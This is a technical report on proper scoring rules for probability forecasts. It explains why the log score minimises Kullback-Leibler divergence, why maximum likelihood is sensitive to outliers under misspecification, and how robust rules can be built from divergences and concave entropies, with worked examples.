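# Robust proper scoring rules derived from statistical divergences, and why the log score minimises Kullback-Leibler divergence

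## Scoring probability forecasts: the basic ideas

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast by giving it a number based on the announced distribution and the outcome that occurred. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the distribution she believes. Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules to check weather forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them to fit models to data. The best known, the logarithmic score, underlies maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical estimation. Maximum likelihood can give poor estimates when the model is slightly wrong or a few observations are far from the rest, so statisticians have built other proper rules that are less sensitive to these problems.

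The idea began with Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau, who wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster graded on an arbitrary scale may end up "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will happen. Brier proposed a quadratic score instead. I. J. Good followed with the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), offering it as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and noting its connection with information theory. John McCarthy stated the general requirement in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as one of paying a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities, which "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule". According to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the word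 "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

### Forecasts, penalties and propriety

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of something not yet known. Here f is the forecast, y is the outcome that occurs, and f(y) is the probability f assigns to y (for a continuous quantity such as temperature, the probability density at y). A scoring rule S(f, y) gives the penalty for forecasting f when y occurs.

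In this report, lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while most recent work treats them as penalties, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Formulas from sources that maximise scores therefore appear here with their signs reversed.

The forecaster does not know y in advance, so what matters to her is the expected penalty. Let g be the distribution that actually generates the outcome, and let S(f, g) be the average of S(f, y) over outcomes drawn from g. The rule is proper if

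S(g, g) ≤ S(f, g) for every f and every g,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when f = g. A forecaster who believes g then has no reason to announce anything else.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. For example, a rule might penalise a forecaster by the absolute error |p − y|, where p is the probability of rain she announces and y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming that rain is certain. The squared error passes the test because her expected penalty becomes 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7.

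The squared version is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score. For any number of outcomes it is

S(f, y) = (1 − f(y))² + the sum of f(k)² over all outcomes k other than y,

which multiplies out to 1 − 2f(y) + Σ f(k)², with the sum now over every outcome. It runs from 0, for certainty about the right outcome, to 2, for certainty about a wrong one. (With two outcomes it is exactly twice the squared error of the rain example.) The logarithmic score, or log score, is

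S(f, y) = −log f(y).

The log score is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. It depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, whereas the Brier score uses the probabilities it gave to all possible outcomes. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecast that gave the outcome probability zero receives an infinite penalty.

Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant does not change how it ranks forecasts. Neither does adding a term that depends only on the outcome y, because that term is the same whatever the forecast. The same rule therefore appears in different forms in different papers.

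### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect forecaster pays something on average, because the outcome is uncertain. That unavoidable expected penalty is the entropy of the scoring rule, H(g) = S(g, g). What an imperfect forecaster pays on top of it is the divergence:

D(g, f) = S(f, g) − S(g, g).

Under a proper scoring rule, S(g, g) is never larger than S(f, g), so the divergence D(g, f) = S(f, g) − S(g, g) is never negative. If the rule is strictly proper, the divergence is zero only when f = g. Writing H(g) for S(g, g), the expected penalty is S(f, g) = H(g) + D(g, f), and the forecaster controls only D(g, f).

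For the Brier score, the expected penalty is 1 − 2Σ g(k)f(k) + Σ f(k)² and the entropy is 1 − Σ g(k)². Subtracting the entropy from the expected penalty gives the divergence, Σ (g(k) − f(k))², which is the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. This sum is zero when f = g and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's entropy, −Σ g(k) log g(k), and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ g(k) log(g(k)/f(k)). With a continuous outcome, integrals replace the sums. A divergence need not be a distance in the everyday sense. For example, exchanging g and f generally changes the KL divergence.

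Brier's own example shows the split. He listed ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42, the best possible score for a constant forecast. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is the squared distance between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7). The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because the forecaster could tell wet occasions from dry ones and varied the probability accordingly.

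An example with three outcomes illustrates both rules. Suppose that a weekend has zero, one or two rainy days with true probabilities g = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and that the forecast is f = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| | True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rainy day | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.511 |
| One rainy day | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.204 |
| Two rainy days | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 2.303 |
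| Expected penalty S(f, g) | | | 0.640 | 1.077 |
| Entropy H(g) | | | 0.620 | 1.030 |
| Divergence D(g, f) | | | 0.020 | 0.047 |

The quadratic divergence can also be calculated directly as 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. The two errors of 0.1 contribute differently to the KL divergence. Overstating the chance of a dry weekend contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) = −0.091, and halving the chance of a wet one contributes 0.2 × log 2 = +0.139. The log score depends on ratios of probabilities, and an error of a given size changes the ratio more when the probability is small.

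### Fitting a model and comparing forecasts

We observe only data drawn from g, so we estimate the expected penalty S(f, g) with the average penalty over n observations, (1/n) Σ S(f, yᵢ). This average has two uses.

Scoring rules can be used to estimate the parameter θ of a model, which is a family of distributions f_θ. The statistician picks the θ with the lowest average penalty on the data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood. As the sample grows, the average approaches S(f_θ, g) = H(g) + D(g, f_θ). The entropy H(g) does not depend on θ, so minimising the score amounts to minimising the divergence from g to the model. In *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) stress the practical benefit of not having to estimate the density g separately, as many other minimum-distance methods require.

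Scoring rules are also used to compare finished forecasts. Two forecasters issue distributions for the same series of events, and the one with the lower average penalty ranks higher. Forecasting platforms do this routinely. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The events should be the same for both forecasters, because entropy then cancels in the difference between their scores. If the events differ, a forecaster in a calm climate may beat a better one in a changeable climate simply because her weather is easier to predict. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average penalty according to where it falls between those of a reference forecast and an ideal one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the original rule is proper.

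Every strictly proper rule ranks the perfect forecast first, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In the rainy weekend example, suppose a second forecaster announces (0.38, 0.42, 0.20). Her quadratic divergence is 0.029, worse than the first forecaster's 0.020, but her KL divergence is 0.036, better than the first forecaster's 0.047. She misplaced more probability overall but gave the rarest outcome its correct probability. More data would not resolve the disagreement between the two rules, because these are the exact long-run values.

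In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) identified conditions under which such conflicts cannot arise. If both forecasters use correct models without estimation error, and one knows everything the other knows, every suitable rule ranks them the same way. This holds for proper scoring rules because the better-informed forecaster announces the true distribution given her information, so her expected penalty on each occasion is at or below her rival's under any proper rule. Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions. Merkle and Steyvers tested a family of proper rules in 2013 and, according to *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025), found very similar rankings under some rules and obviously different ones under others. Waghmare and Ziegel regard the disagreement as unavoidable and conclude that the user has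 to choose the rule to suit the application.

### When the model is wrong

The same thing happens in estimation. A model is misspecified when no value of θ makes f_θ equal to g. If some value θ₀ does, the model is well specified, and the divergence for every strictly proper rule is zero at θ₀ and positive wherever the model gives a different distribution. The estimates from all these rules therefore approach θ₀ as the data accumulate. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) treats the choice of rule as "largely insignificant" for a well-specified model. That is fair in the limit, but in a finite sample the estimates still differ, and some rules use the data more efficiently than others.

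If the model is misspecified, the divergence never reaches zero. The fit approaches the best-fitting, or pseudo-true, parameter, which is the θ that minimises D(g, f_θ). Strict propriety means that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, but it doesn't determine how fast the divergence grows as they differ in different ways, so different rules can have different best-fitting parameters.

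In the rainy weekend example, suppose an analyst assumes that Saturday and Sunday are independent, each with the same chance θ of rain. The model probabilities of none, one or two rainy days are then (1 − θ)², 2θ(1 − θ) and θ². No θ reproduces the true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because wet days cluster together. Minimising the KL divergence gives θ = 0.35 and the distribution (0.42, 0.46, 0.12). Minimising the quadratic divergence gives θ ≈ 0.28 and (0.52, 0.40, 0.08). The KL fit matches the average number of rainy days exactly, while the quadratic fit is much closer on the chance of a dry weekend. If the two days had been independent with a 0.35 chance of rain, minimising either divergence would have given θ = 0.35.

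Which answer is better depends on the analyst's purpose. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the pseudo-true parameter as the actual target of the fit and leaves the user to judge whether that target is acceptable. Standard errors that allow for misspecification do not settle this, because they measure how precisely the data locate the target, which may still be the wrong one. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) are more sceptical in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. They studied Bayesian decision-makers in a class of linear estimation problems and found that beliefs settle on the pseudo-true value only under special prior assumptions, and that small changes to those assumptions undo the result.

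An outlier is an observation far from the bulk of the data, in a region where the main distribution has almost no density. A standard way to model outliers is contamination, in which a small share ε of the data follows some outlier distribution h and the rest follows the main distribution g₀. The distribution of the data is then g = (1 − ε)g₀ + εh. Even if the model contains g₀, it usually does not contain this mixture, so contamination is a form of misspecification.

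Suppose that an instrument's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that a fault makes 5% of them come out near 20. An analyst uses the log score to fit a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean. The estimate is the average of all the readings, which, with many readings, is close to 0.05 × 20 = 1. Of these normal curves, the one centred at 1 has the lowest expected log penalty under g, but it describes neither the sound readings nor the faulty ones. This can happen even though the log score is proper, because propriety is defined with respect to g, which includes the faulty readings. A robust proper rule also gives the best expected score to a perfect forecast of the whole mixture, but it can rank the imperfect normal curves differently. With a suitable rule, the normal curve with the smallest divergence is centred close to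 0.

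## Why the log score finds the closest model in Kullback-Leibler divergence

In the example of the faulty instrument, maximum likelihood centred the normal curve at 1, where there were very few readings. This happened because maximum likelihood selects the model with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of the data, including the faulty readings. A few lines of algebra show why it selects that model.

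### The identity

For a model f_θ and outcomes drawn from g, the expected log score is

S(f_θ, g) = −∫ g(y) log f_θ(y) dy.

Adding and subtracting ∫ g(y) log g(y) dy leaves the value unchanged:

S(f_θ, g) = −∫ g(y) log g(y) dy + ∫ g(y) log g(y) dy − ∫ g(y) log f_θ(y) dy.

The first term is the Shannon entropy H(g). The other two combine, because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio:

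S(f_θ, g) = H(g) + ∫ g(y) log( g(y) / f_θ(y) ) dy = H(g) + KL(g, f_θ).

The parameter θ appears only in the last term, so if the entropy of g is finite, the θ that minimises the expected log score also minimises the KL divergence.

The same expression shows that the log score is strictly proper. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = f(y)/g(y) and averaging over g gives

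−KL(g, f) = ∫ g log(f/g) ≤ ∫ g (f/g − 1) = ∫ f − ∫ g ≤ 0,

where the integrals run over the region in which g is positive. There g integrates to 1 and f to at most 1. So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when f and g are the same distribution.

With a continuous outcome, the entropy depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds log 100, about 4.6 nats, to every penalty. The KL divergence does not change, because the factor of 100 cancels in the ratio g/f. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that it also stays the same under any smooth transformation of the outcome, such as forecasting the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall. Differences between forecasters' log scores stay the same too, whereas several other proper rules can reverse the forecasters' ranking.

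### From the expectation to the data

An analyst who does not know g uses the average penalty over the observations, −(1/n) Σ log f_θ(yᵢ). For each fixed θ, this average approaches S(f_θ, g) by the law of large numbers. Minimising it is maximum likelihood, because Σ log f_θ(yᵢ) is the log of the density the model gives to the whole sample.

For counts, the identity also holds exactly within the sample, with the observed frequencies in place of g. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) state in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* that, for any proper rule, minimising the total score is equivalent to minimising the rule's divergence from the observed frequencies to the model. Suppose 100 weekends match the rainy-weekend probabilities exactly, with 50 dry, 30 with one wet day and 20 with two. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ in the model of independent days is the share of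 wet days, 70 out of 200, or 0.35. This is the same θ that minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence earlier.

By the law of large numbers, the average penalty converges at each θ, but its lowest point may not converge if the speed of convergence varies greatly with θ. The proofs therefore require the convergence to be uniform over θ, and the limiting curve to have a single lowest point for the estimate to approach.

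Three papers established what happens when the model is wrong. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian posterior then concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from g. In 1967 Peter Huber proved that maximum likelihood estimates converge, and are approximately normal in large samples, without assuming that the model contains g. His formula for their variance is now known as the sandwich. In econometrics, White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) showed that the estimate converges to the KL-best parameter, which may not be the quantity the analyst wants. In a review of White's later monograph, Cosma Shalizi describes convergence to the best approximation instead of the truth as a weaker notion of consistency. White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and supplied replacements.

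The model that best fits the rainy weekends in KL divergence gets the average number of wet days right but understates the chance that both days are wet. It might be good enough for someone planning the water supply, but not for someone insuring a two-day festival.

### Which direction, and what it means for the tails

The log score always leads to KL(g, f), which averages log(g/f) over outcomes drawn from g. The data come from g, so an average over the data can estimate this divergence up to the unknown entropy of g. The reverse divergence, KL(f, g), averages log(f/g) over outcomes drawn from the model f, so computing it would require the value of g at each of those outcomes, which the analyst does not know.

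The direction matters most where one density is much smaller than the other. KL(g, f) is large if g puts appreciable probability in a region where f puts almost none, and infinite if f puts none there. It's much less sensitive to the opposite mistake, in which f spreads probability over regions where no outcomes occur. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A normal forecast with the right mean but twice the standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, and one with half the standard deviation has a divergence of 0.81 nats.

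Du used pairs like this one to show how proper rules disagree. The log score and the quadratic score favour the wide forecast, while the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, rates the two equally. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares cumulative probabilities and is widely used in meteorology, favours the narrow one. Du warns against concluding that any of these rules always favours wide or narrow forecasts, because the result is specific to these normal curves.

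### A normal model for a 90/10 mixture

A mixture makes the effect of the tails easy to calculate. Suppose that 90% of the data come from N(0, 1) and 10% from N(5, 9), which has mean 5 and standard deviation 3:

g = 0.9 N(0, 1) + 0.1 N(5, 9).

An analyst fits a single normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². Its expected log score is

S(f, g) = ½ log(2πσ²) + E[(y − μ)²] / (2σ²),

where E denotes the average under g. Let m and V be the true mean and variance of g. Then E[(y − μ)²] = V + (m − μ)², which is smallest at μ = m. With μ = m, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = V. The KL-best normal curve therefore has the same mean and variance as the data, whatever shape g has.

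Here the mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The average of y² is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (9 + 25) = 4.3, so the variance is 4.3 − 0.5² = 4.05. Although 90% of the data are standard normal, the fitted curve is twice as wide as the standard normal and is centred 0.5 to the right of it. The fitted curve assigns probability 0.37 to the interval from −1 to 1, which contains 62% of the data.

The table compares this curve with N(0, 1), which describes the main component perfectly.

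| Part of the data | Share | Average log penalty of N(0, 1) | Average log penalty of N(0.5, 4.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main component, N(0, 1) | 0.9 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| Outlying component, N(5, 9) | 0.1 | 17.92 | 5.23 |
| Whole mixture | 1 | 3.07 | 2.12 |

The standard normal scores 0.35 nats better on nine observations in ten but 12.7 nats worse on the tenth, so on average the wide curve scores better by 0.95 nats per observation. This is also the difference between the two KL divergences, because the entropy of g cancels.

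The reverse divergence, KL(f, g), is much smaller for the standard normal. Because g is everywhere at least 0.9 times the N(0, 1) density, KL(f, g) is at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. KL(g, f), the divergence that the log score minimises, is more than 0.95 nats for the same density.

The mixture comes from *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2024). They drew 1,000 observations from it and fitted a normal model by ordinary Bayesian updating, which has the same target as maximum likelihood in large samples. The outliers pulled the fitted distribution away from the bulk of the data.

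### The cause: an unbounded penalty

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, attributes this behaviour to −log f growing without limit as f approaches 0. The log score is 4.6 nats for an outcome with a forecast probability of 1%, and 27.6 nats for one with a probability of one in a trillion. The Brier score never exceeds 2.

A normal density falls off so quickly that very large penalties are common. At a distance of z standard deviations from the centre, the log penalty is z²/2 plus a constant. Under a standard normal curve, a reading of 20 from the faulty instrument has a penalty of about 201 nats, while a typical sound reading has a penalty of between one and two. The easiest way to reduce the total penalty is to move or widen the curve, even though this makes the fit slightly worse for every sound reading. An outlier affects the fit however far away it is.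 If the outlying component of the mixture were centred at 50 instead of 5, the KL-best normal would have mean 5 and variance 226.8.

How fast the penalty grows also depends on the model. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near the centre but has heavier tails. Ten units from the centre, its log penalty is only 9 nats higher than at the centre, compared with 50 for the standard normal. Jewson and colleagues plotted this t distribution beside a normal with variance 1.16 and found the two densities almost indistinguishable by eye. Yet the two models led to very different fits on the contaminated data, so an analyst who chose the normal for convenience would unknowingly have made an assumption about the tails that greatly changed the fit.

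The traditional way to protect a fit from outliers is to replace the normal with a heavy-tailed model, and it often works. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, object that the same model then has to express the analyst's best guess about the process and also protect the fit. They would rather keep the best-guess model and change the divergence.

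They also argue that KL divergence can be a poor guide to the quality of decisions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that g and f give to any event. If the total variation is at most ε and the gains from a decision lie between 0 and 1, then acting on f instead of g lowers the expected gain by at most 2ε. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but total variation can also be small when KL divergence is large. For example, if a model gives probability zero to an event whose true probability is 0.001 and is otherwise almost exactly right, its KL divergence from g is infinite, but its total variation from g is about 0.001, so decisions based on it lose at most about 0.002 in expected gain.

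This argument depends on the stakes being bounded. A bookmaker who offers odds in proportion to her probabilities can lose an enormous amount on an event she thought nearly impossible, and Jewson and colleagues accept that tails matter in such cases. The KL fit is also right for anyone who needs the mean and variance of all the data, including outliers, such as an insurer who must account for large claims when setting prices.

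### Why the log score is unique

Another argument for the log score is that it is local, meaning that its penalty depends on the forecast only through f(y), the probability or density at the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is not local.

The log score is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version for discrete outcomes in 1966. The result is more often credited to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, who was working on the design of experiments. A scientist seldom knows what her results will be worth, so one proposal was to choose the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information. Bernardo showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, provided that the utility of reporting a distribution meets a reasonable constraint. Dawid and colleagues give the exact statement for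 more than two outcomes: a local rule is proper if and only if it has the form

S(f, y) = a(y) − λ log f(y), with λ > 0.

Every such rule ranks forecasts exactly as the log score does.

For three outcomes, the proof needs only basic calculus. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, gives it in a footnote. Let s(x) be the penalty when the forecast gave probability x to the actual outcome. The expected penalty is

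g₁ s(f₁) + g₂ s(f₂) + g₃ s(1 − f₁ − f₂).

If the rule is proper, this has its minimum at f = g, so its derivatives with respect to f₁ and f₂ are zero there. That gives

g₁ s′(g₁) = g₂ s′(g₂) = g₃ s′(g₃).

Since this holds for every g, x s′(x) is the same at any two probabilities that can occur together in one distribution. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 cannot occur together, but each can occur with 0.05, so x s′(x) is the same at both. The same reasoning applies to any two values between 0 and 1, so x s′(x) equals some constant −λ. Integrating s′(x) = −λ/x gives s(x) = −λ log x plus a constant.

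Waghmare and Ziegel have a short proof for densities. They write the local rule as s(y, f(y)) and let s_z be its derivative with respect to the density. A general formula that recovers any smooth proper rule from its entropy then gives

S(f, y) = s(y, f(y)) + f(y) s_z(y, f(y)) − ∫ f(x)² s_z(x, f(x)) dx.

The left side is s(y, f(y)) by definition, so the last two terms must cancel. The integral has the same value for every y, so f(y) s_z(y, f(y)) must be constant, and the solution is again a logarithm.

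With only two outcomes, every scoring rule is local. The probability of rain fixes the probability of no rain, so the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. This makes even the Brier score local. McCutcheon constructs another strictly proper two-outcome rule, whose penalty jumps at probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. He also proves that with three or more outcomes, the smoothness assumption is unnecessary if the penalty always falls as the probability given to the actual outcome rises.

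### How persuasive is locality?

McCutcheon argues for locality with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. If the coin lands tails, Amy thinks the chance of a six is 1/3 and Beatrice thinks it is 1/2. Their forecasts for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for Amy and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for Beatrice. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Their log penalties are equal because both gave heads the same probability.

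Du similarly objects that, under a non-local rule, a forecast can score better than another that gave the actual outcome more probability. In one of his examples, a forecast has two humps with a gap between them, and its CRPS is best when the outcome falls in the middle of the gap, where the forecast density is zero. Du concedes that locality alone does not determine which rule to use, and he recommends only that forecasters always report the log score among their results.

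Log penalties also add up consistently when an event has several parts. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo, and both treat the cities as independent. It then rains in both cities. In McCutcheon's calculation, adding the squared errors for the two cities gives 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.48 for the second, so the second wins. Applying the Brier score to the four joint outcomes gives 0.75 and 0.84, so the first wins. With the log score, the second wins by the same margin either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

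The obvious drawback of a local rule is that it ignores how close the forecast came. The LessWrong article *scoring rules* describes two forecasters who gave the same probability to the actual number of goals in a football match, but the second also put a lot of probability on numbers far from it. Their log scores are equal, while CRPS penalises the second forecaster more. This hardly matters if the outcomes have no natural order, as with the winner of an election. It matters more for temperatures or river levels, where a forecast that is slightly off is often much more useful than one that is far off.

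In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score's infinite penalty makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something extremely improbable that then happens. He also thought the score too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is seldom a good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. McCutcheon replies that such differences usually have little effect on the average score. If a coin lands on its edge with a true probability of 10⁻⁵, a forecaster who says 10⁻¹⁰ loses about 0.0001 nats per toss in expectation, and one who says 10⁻⁵⁰ loses about 0.001.

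That answer works well for a person who chooses each probability and can avoid absurd ones. It is much weaker for a fitted model, whose tail probabilities come from a formula that the analyst probably chose for other reasons. A standard normal model gives a reading of 20 a density below 10⁻⁸⁷. Nobody believes that number, and faults that produce such readings may occur once in twenty measurements.

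The case for locality is therefore strongest for grading finished forecasts of unordered events. For estimation, efficiency is a better argument for the log score, because maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal under mild conditions if the model is correct. When outliers are likely, requiring locality is a serious drawback, because with more than two outcomes the only proper local rule is the logarithm, whose penalty is unbounded. A robust proper rule has to use something besides f(y). The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives of the density at the outcome, and the beta and gamma scores use an integral over the whole forecast density.

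## How to build a scoring rule from a divergence

An analyst who wants a fit less sensitive to outliers could start from a divergence with that property and work back to the scoring rule. Every proper scoring rule has a divergence, but a divergence has a proper scoring rule only if it can be estimated from raw data, up to a term that does not depend on the forecast.

### The splitting condition

The divergence of a scoring rule is S(f, g) − H(g), so it always has the form

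D(g, f) = ∫ g(y) S(f, y) dy + a term in g alone.

The converse also holds. Suppose that D is never negative, is zero when f = g, and splits in this way. The term that depends only on g is the same for every forecast, so the average penalty is lowest where D is lowest, at f = g. S is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if D is zero only at f = g.

For example, the squared distance between two densities multiplies out to

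∫ (g − f)² dy = ∫ g² dy − 2 ∫ g f dy + ∫ f² dy.

The integral of g² does not involve f. The integral of −2gf is the average of −2f(y) under g. The integral of f² is a fixed number once the forecast is known, so it equals its own average under g. The squared distance therefore splits, with

S(f, y) = ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y).

This is the quadratic score for densities, which is the Brier score without its constant 1.

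Broniatowski, Toma and Vajda (2011) formally stated the condition for continuous data, where it matters most, in *Decomposable Pseudodistances and Applications in Statistical Estimation*. A sample of n measurements is a set of isolated points with no density, so the integral of g² isn't finite for the sample, and neither is the sample's squared distance from a normal curve. But the integral doesn't involve θ, so the analyst can drop it and compute the remainder, ∫ f_θ² dx − (2/n) Σ f_θ(yᵢ), for any θ without estimating g.

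The condition also gives a quick check. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂, the term that depends only on g cancels from D(g, f₁) − D(g, f₂), which leaves an average under g. So if g is an equal mixture of two distributions, this difference must equal the average of its values for those two distributions.

### From an entropy to a score

One can start from an entropy instead of trying to split one divergence after another. The entropy of a proper rule is always concave, so a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. Conversely, the construction theorem turns any suitable concave function into a proper rule.

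With two outcomes, the construction can be shown on a graph of the entropy H against the probability of rain, from 0 to 1. The graph of H is an arch. When a forecaster announces p, her penalty is read from the line tangent to the arch at p. It is the line's height at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it stays dry. If the true probability is q, her expected penalty is the line's height at q. The line is never below the arch, so her expected penalty is at least the arch's height at q, and she achieves this minimum by announcing q. The gap between the line and the arch at q is the divergence.

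For the Brier score, the arch is H(p) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of rain. At p = 0.9, its height is 0.18 and its slope is −1.6. The tangent at that point has height 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02 at p = 1 and 0.18 + 1.44 = 1.62 at p = 0. These are the Brier penalties of a 90% forecast on a wet day and a dry day. If the true chance of rain is 0.5, the divergence is the gap between the tangent and the arch at p = 0.5, which is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

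With more outcomes, a plane replaces the line, and a function h_f(y), called a supergradient, replaces the slope. It has to satisfy

H(f) + ∫ h_f(y) (g(y) − f(y)) dy ≥ H(g) for every g.

If H is smooth, h_f(y) is simply the derivative of H with respect to f(y). The scoring rule is

S(f, y) = H(f) + h_f(y) − ∫ h_f(x) f(x) dx.

Averaging this over outcomes from g gives the left side of the inequality, so S(f, g) ≥ H(g). Setting f = g gives S(g, g) = H(g), so the rule is proper.

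Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule with a finite entropy can be built this way. For a proper rule, H(g) is the minimum of S(f, g) over all forecasts f. For each fixed f, S(f, g) is linear in g, so H is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave. The penalty S(f, y), as a function of y, is a supergradient of H at f, and putting it into the formula returns S. Strictly concave entropies correspond to strictly proper rules.

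The finite-outcome version goes back to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage's 1971 work. That year, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to densities on the real line. Gneiting and Raftery proved it for general outcome spaces in a few lines.

The theorem also covers entropies with corners or straight sections. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, consider H = 1 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. Under the resulting rule, the penalty is 0 if the most likely outcome occurs and 1 otherwise. With two outcomes, the graph of H is two straight lines that meet at a peak at 50%. Forecasts of 60% and 90% therefore receive the same penalties, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Many lines touch the graph at the peak without crossing it, and each gives a different pair of penalties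 for a 50% forecast. Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, studies when a general entropy function determines a unique rule.

### Two entropies worked through

Shannon entropy is H(f) = −Σ f(k) log f(k). Its derivative with respect to f(y) is h_f(y) = −log f(y) − 1, and the average of h_f under f is H(f) − 1. The formula gives

S(f, y) = H(f) − log f(y) − 1 − (H(f) − 1) = −log f(y),

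which is the log score.

The entropy H(f) = 1 − Σ f(k)² has derivative h_f(y) = −2f(y), whose average under f is −2Σ f(k)². The formula gives

S(f, y) = 1 − Σ f(k)² − 2f(y) + 2Σ f(k)² = 1 − 2f(y) + Σ f(k)²,

which is the Brier score.

The sum of squares makes the Brier score proper. With −2f(y) alone, the expected penalty would be −2Σ g(k)f(k), and a forecaster would minimise it by putting all her probability on the most likely outcome. The sum Σ f(k)² is largest for such concentrated forecasts, and adding it makes the expected penalty smallest when f = g. The log score needs no such correction because the terms that are the same for every outcome cancel.

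### Bregman scores

Both entropies add up a function of one probability at a time. Grünwald and Dawid describe the whole family of this kind. Take any concave, differentiable function φ and let

H(f) = ∫ φ(f(x)) dx,

with a sum in place of the integral if the outcomes are discrete. The construction gives the separable Bregman score

S(f, y) = φ′(f(y)) + ∫ [φ(f(x)) − f(x) φ′(f(x))] dx,

with the divergence

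D(g, f) = ∫ [φ(f(x)) + φ′(f(x)) (g(x) − f(x)) − φ(g(x))] dx.

At each outcome x, the integrand is the gap at g(x) between the concave curve φ and its tangent at f(x). The divergence is the total of these gaps over all outcomes. Choosing φ(u) = −u log u gives the log score, and φ(u) = −u² gives the quadratic score.

*Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) cites a result of Dawid's that these are the only proper rules that add a function of f(y) to a term that is the same for every outcome. A designer can therefore choose any penalty that depends on f(y) and falls as f(y) rises, and propriety then fixes the other term up to a constant.

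The choice of φ affects the penalty for outliers, which are outcomes where f(y) is almost zero. For the log score, φ′(u) = −log u − 1, which grows without limit as u approaches 0. For the quadratic score, φ′(u) = −2u, which approaches 0. To limit what an outlier can add to the penalty, φ needs a finite slope at zero.

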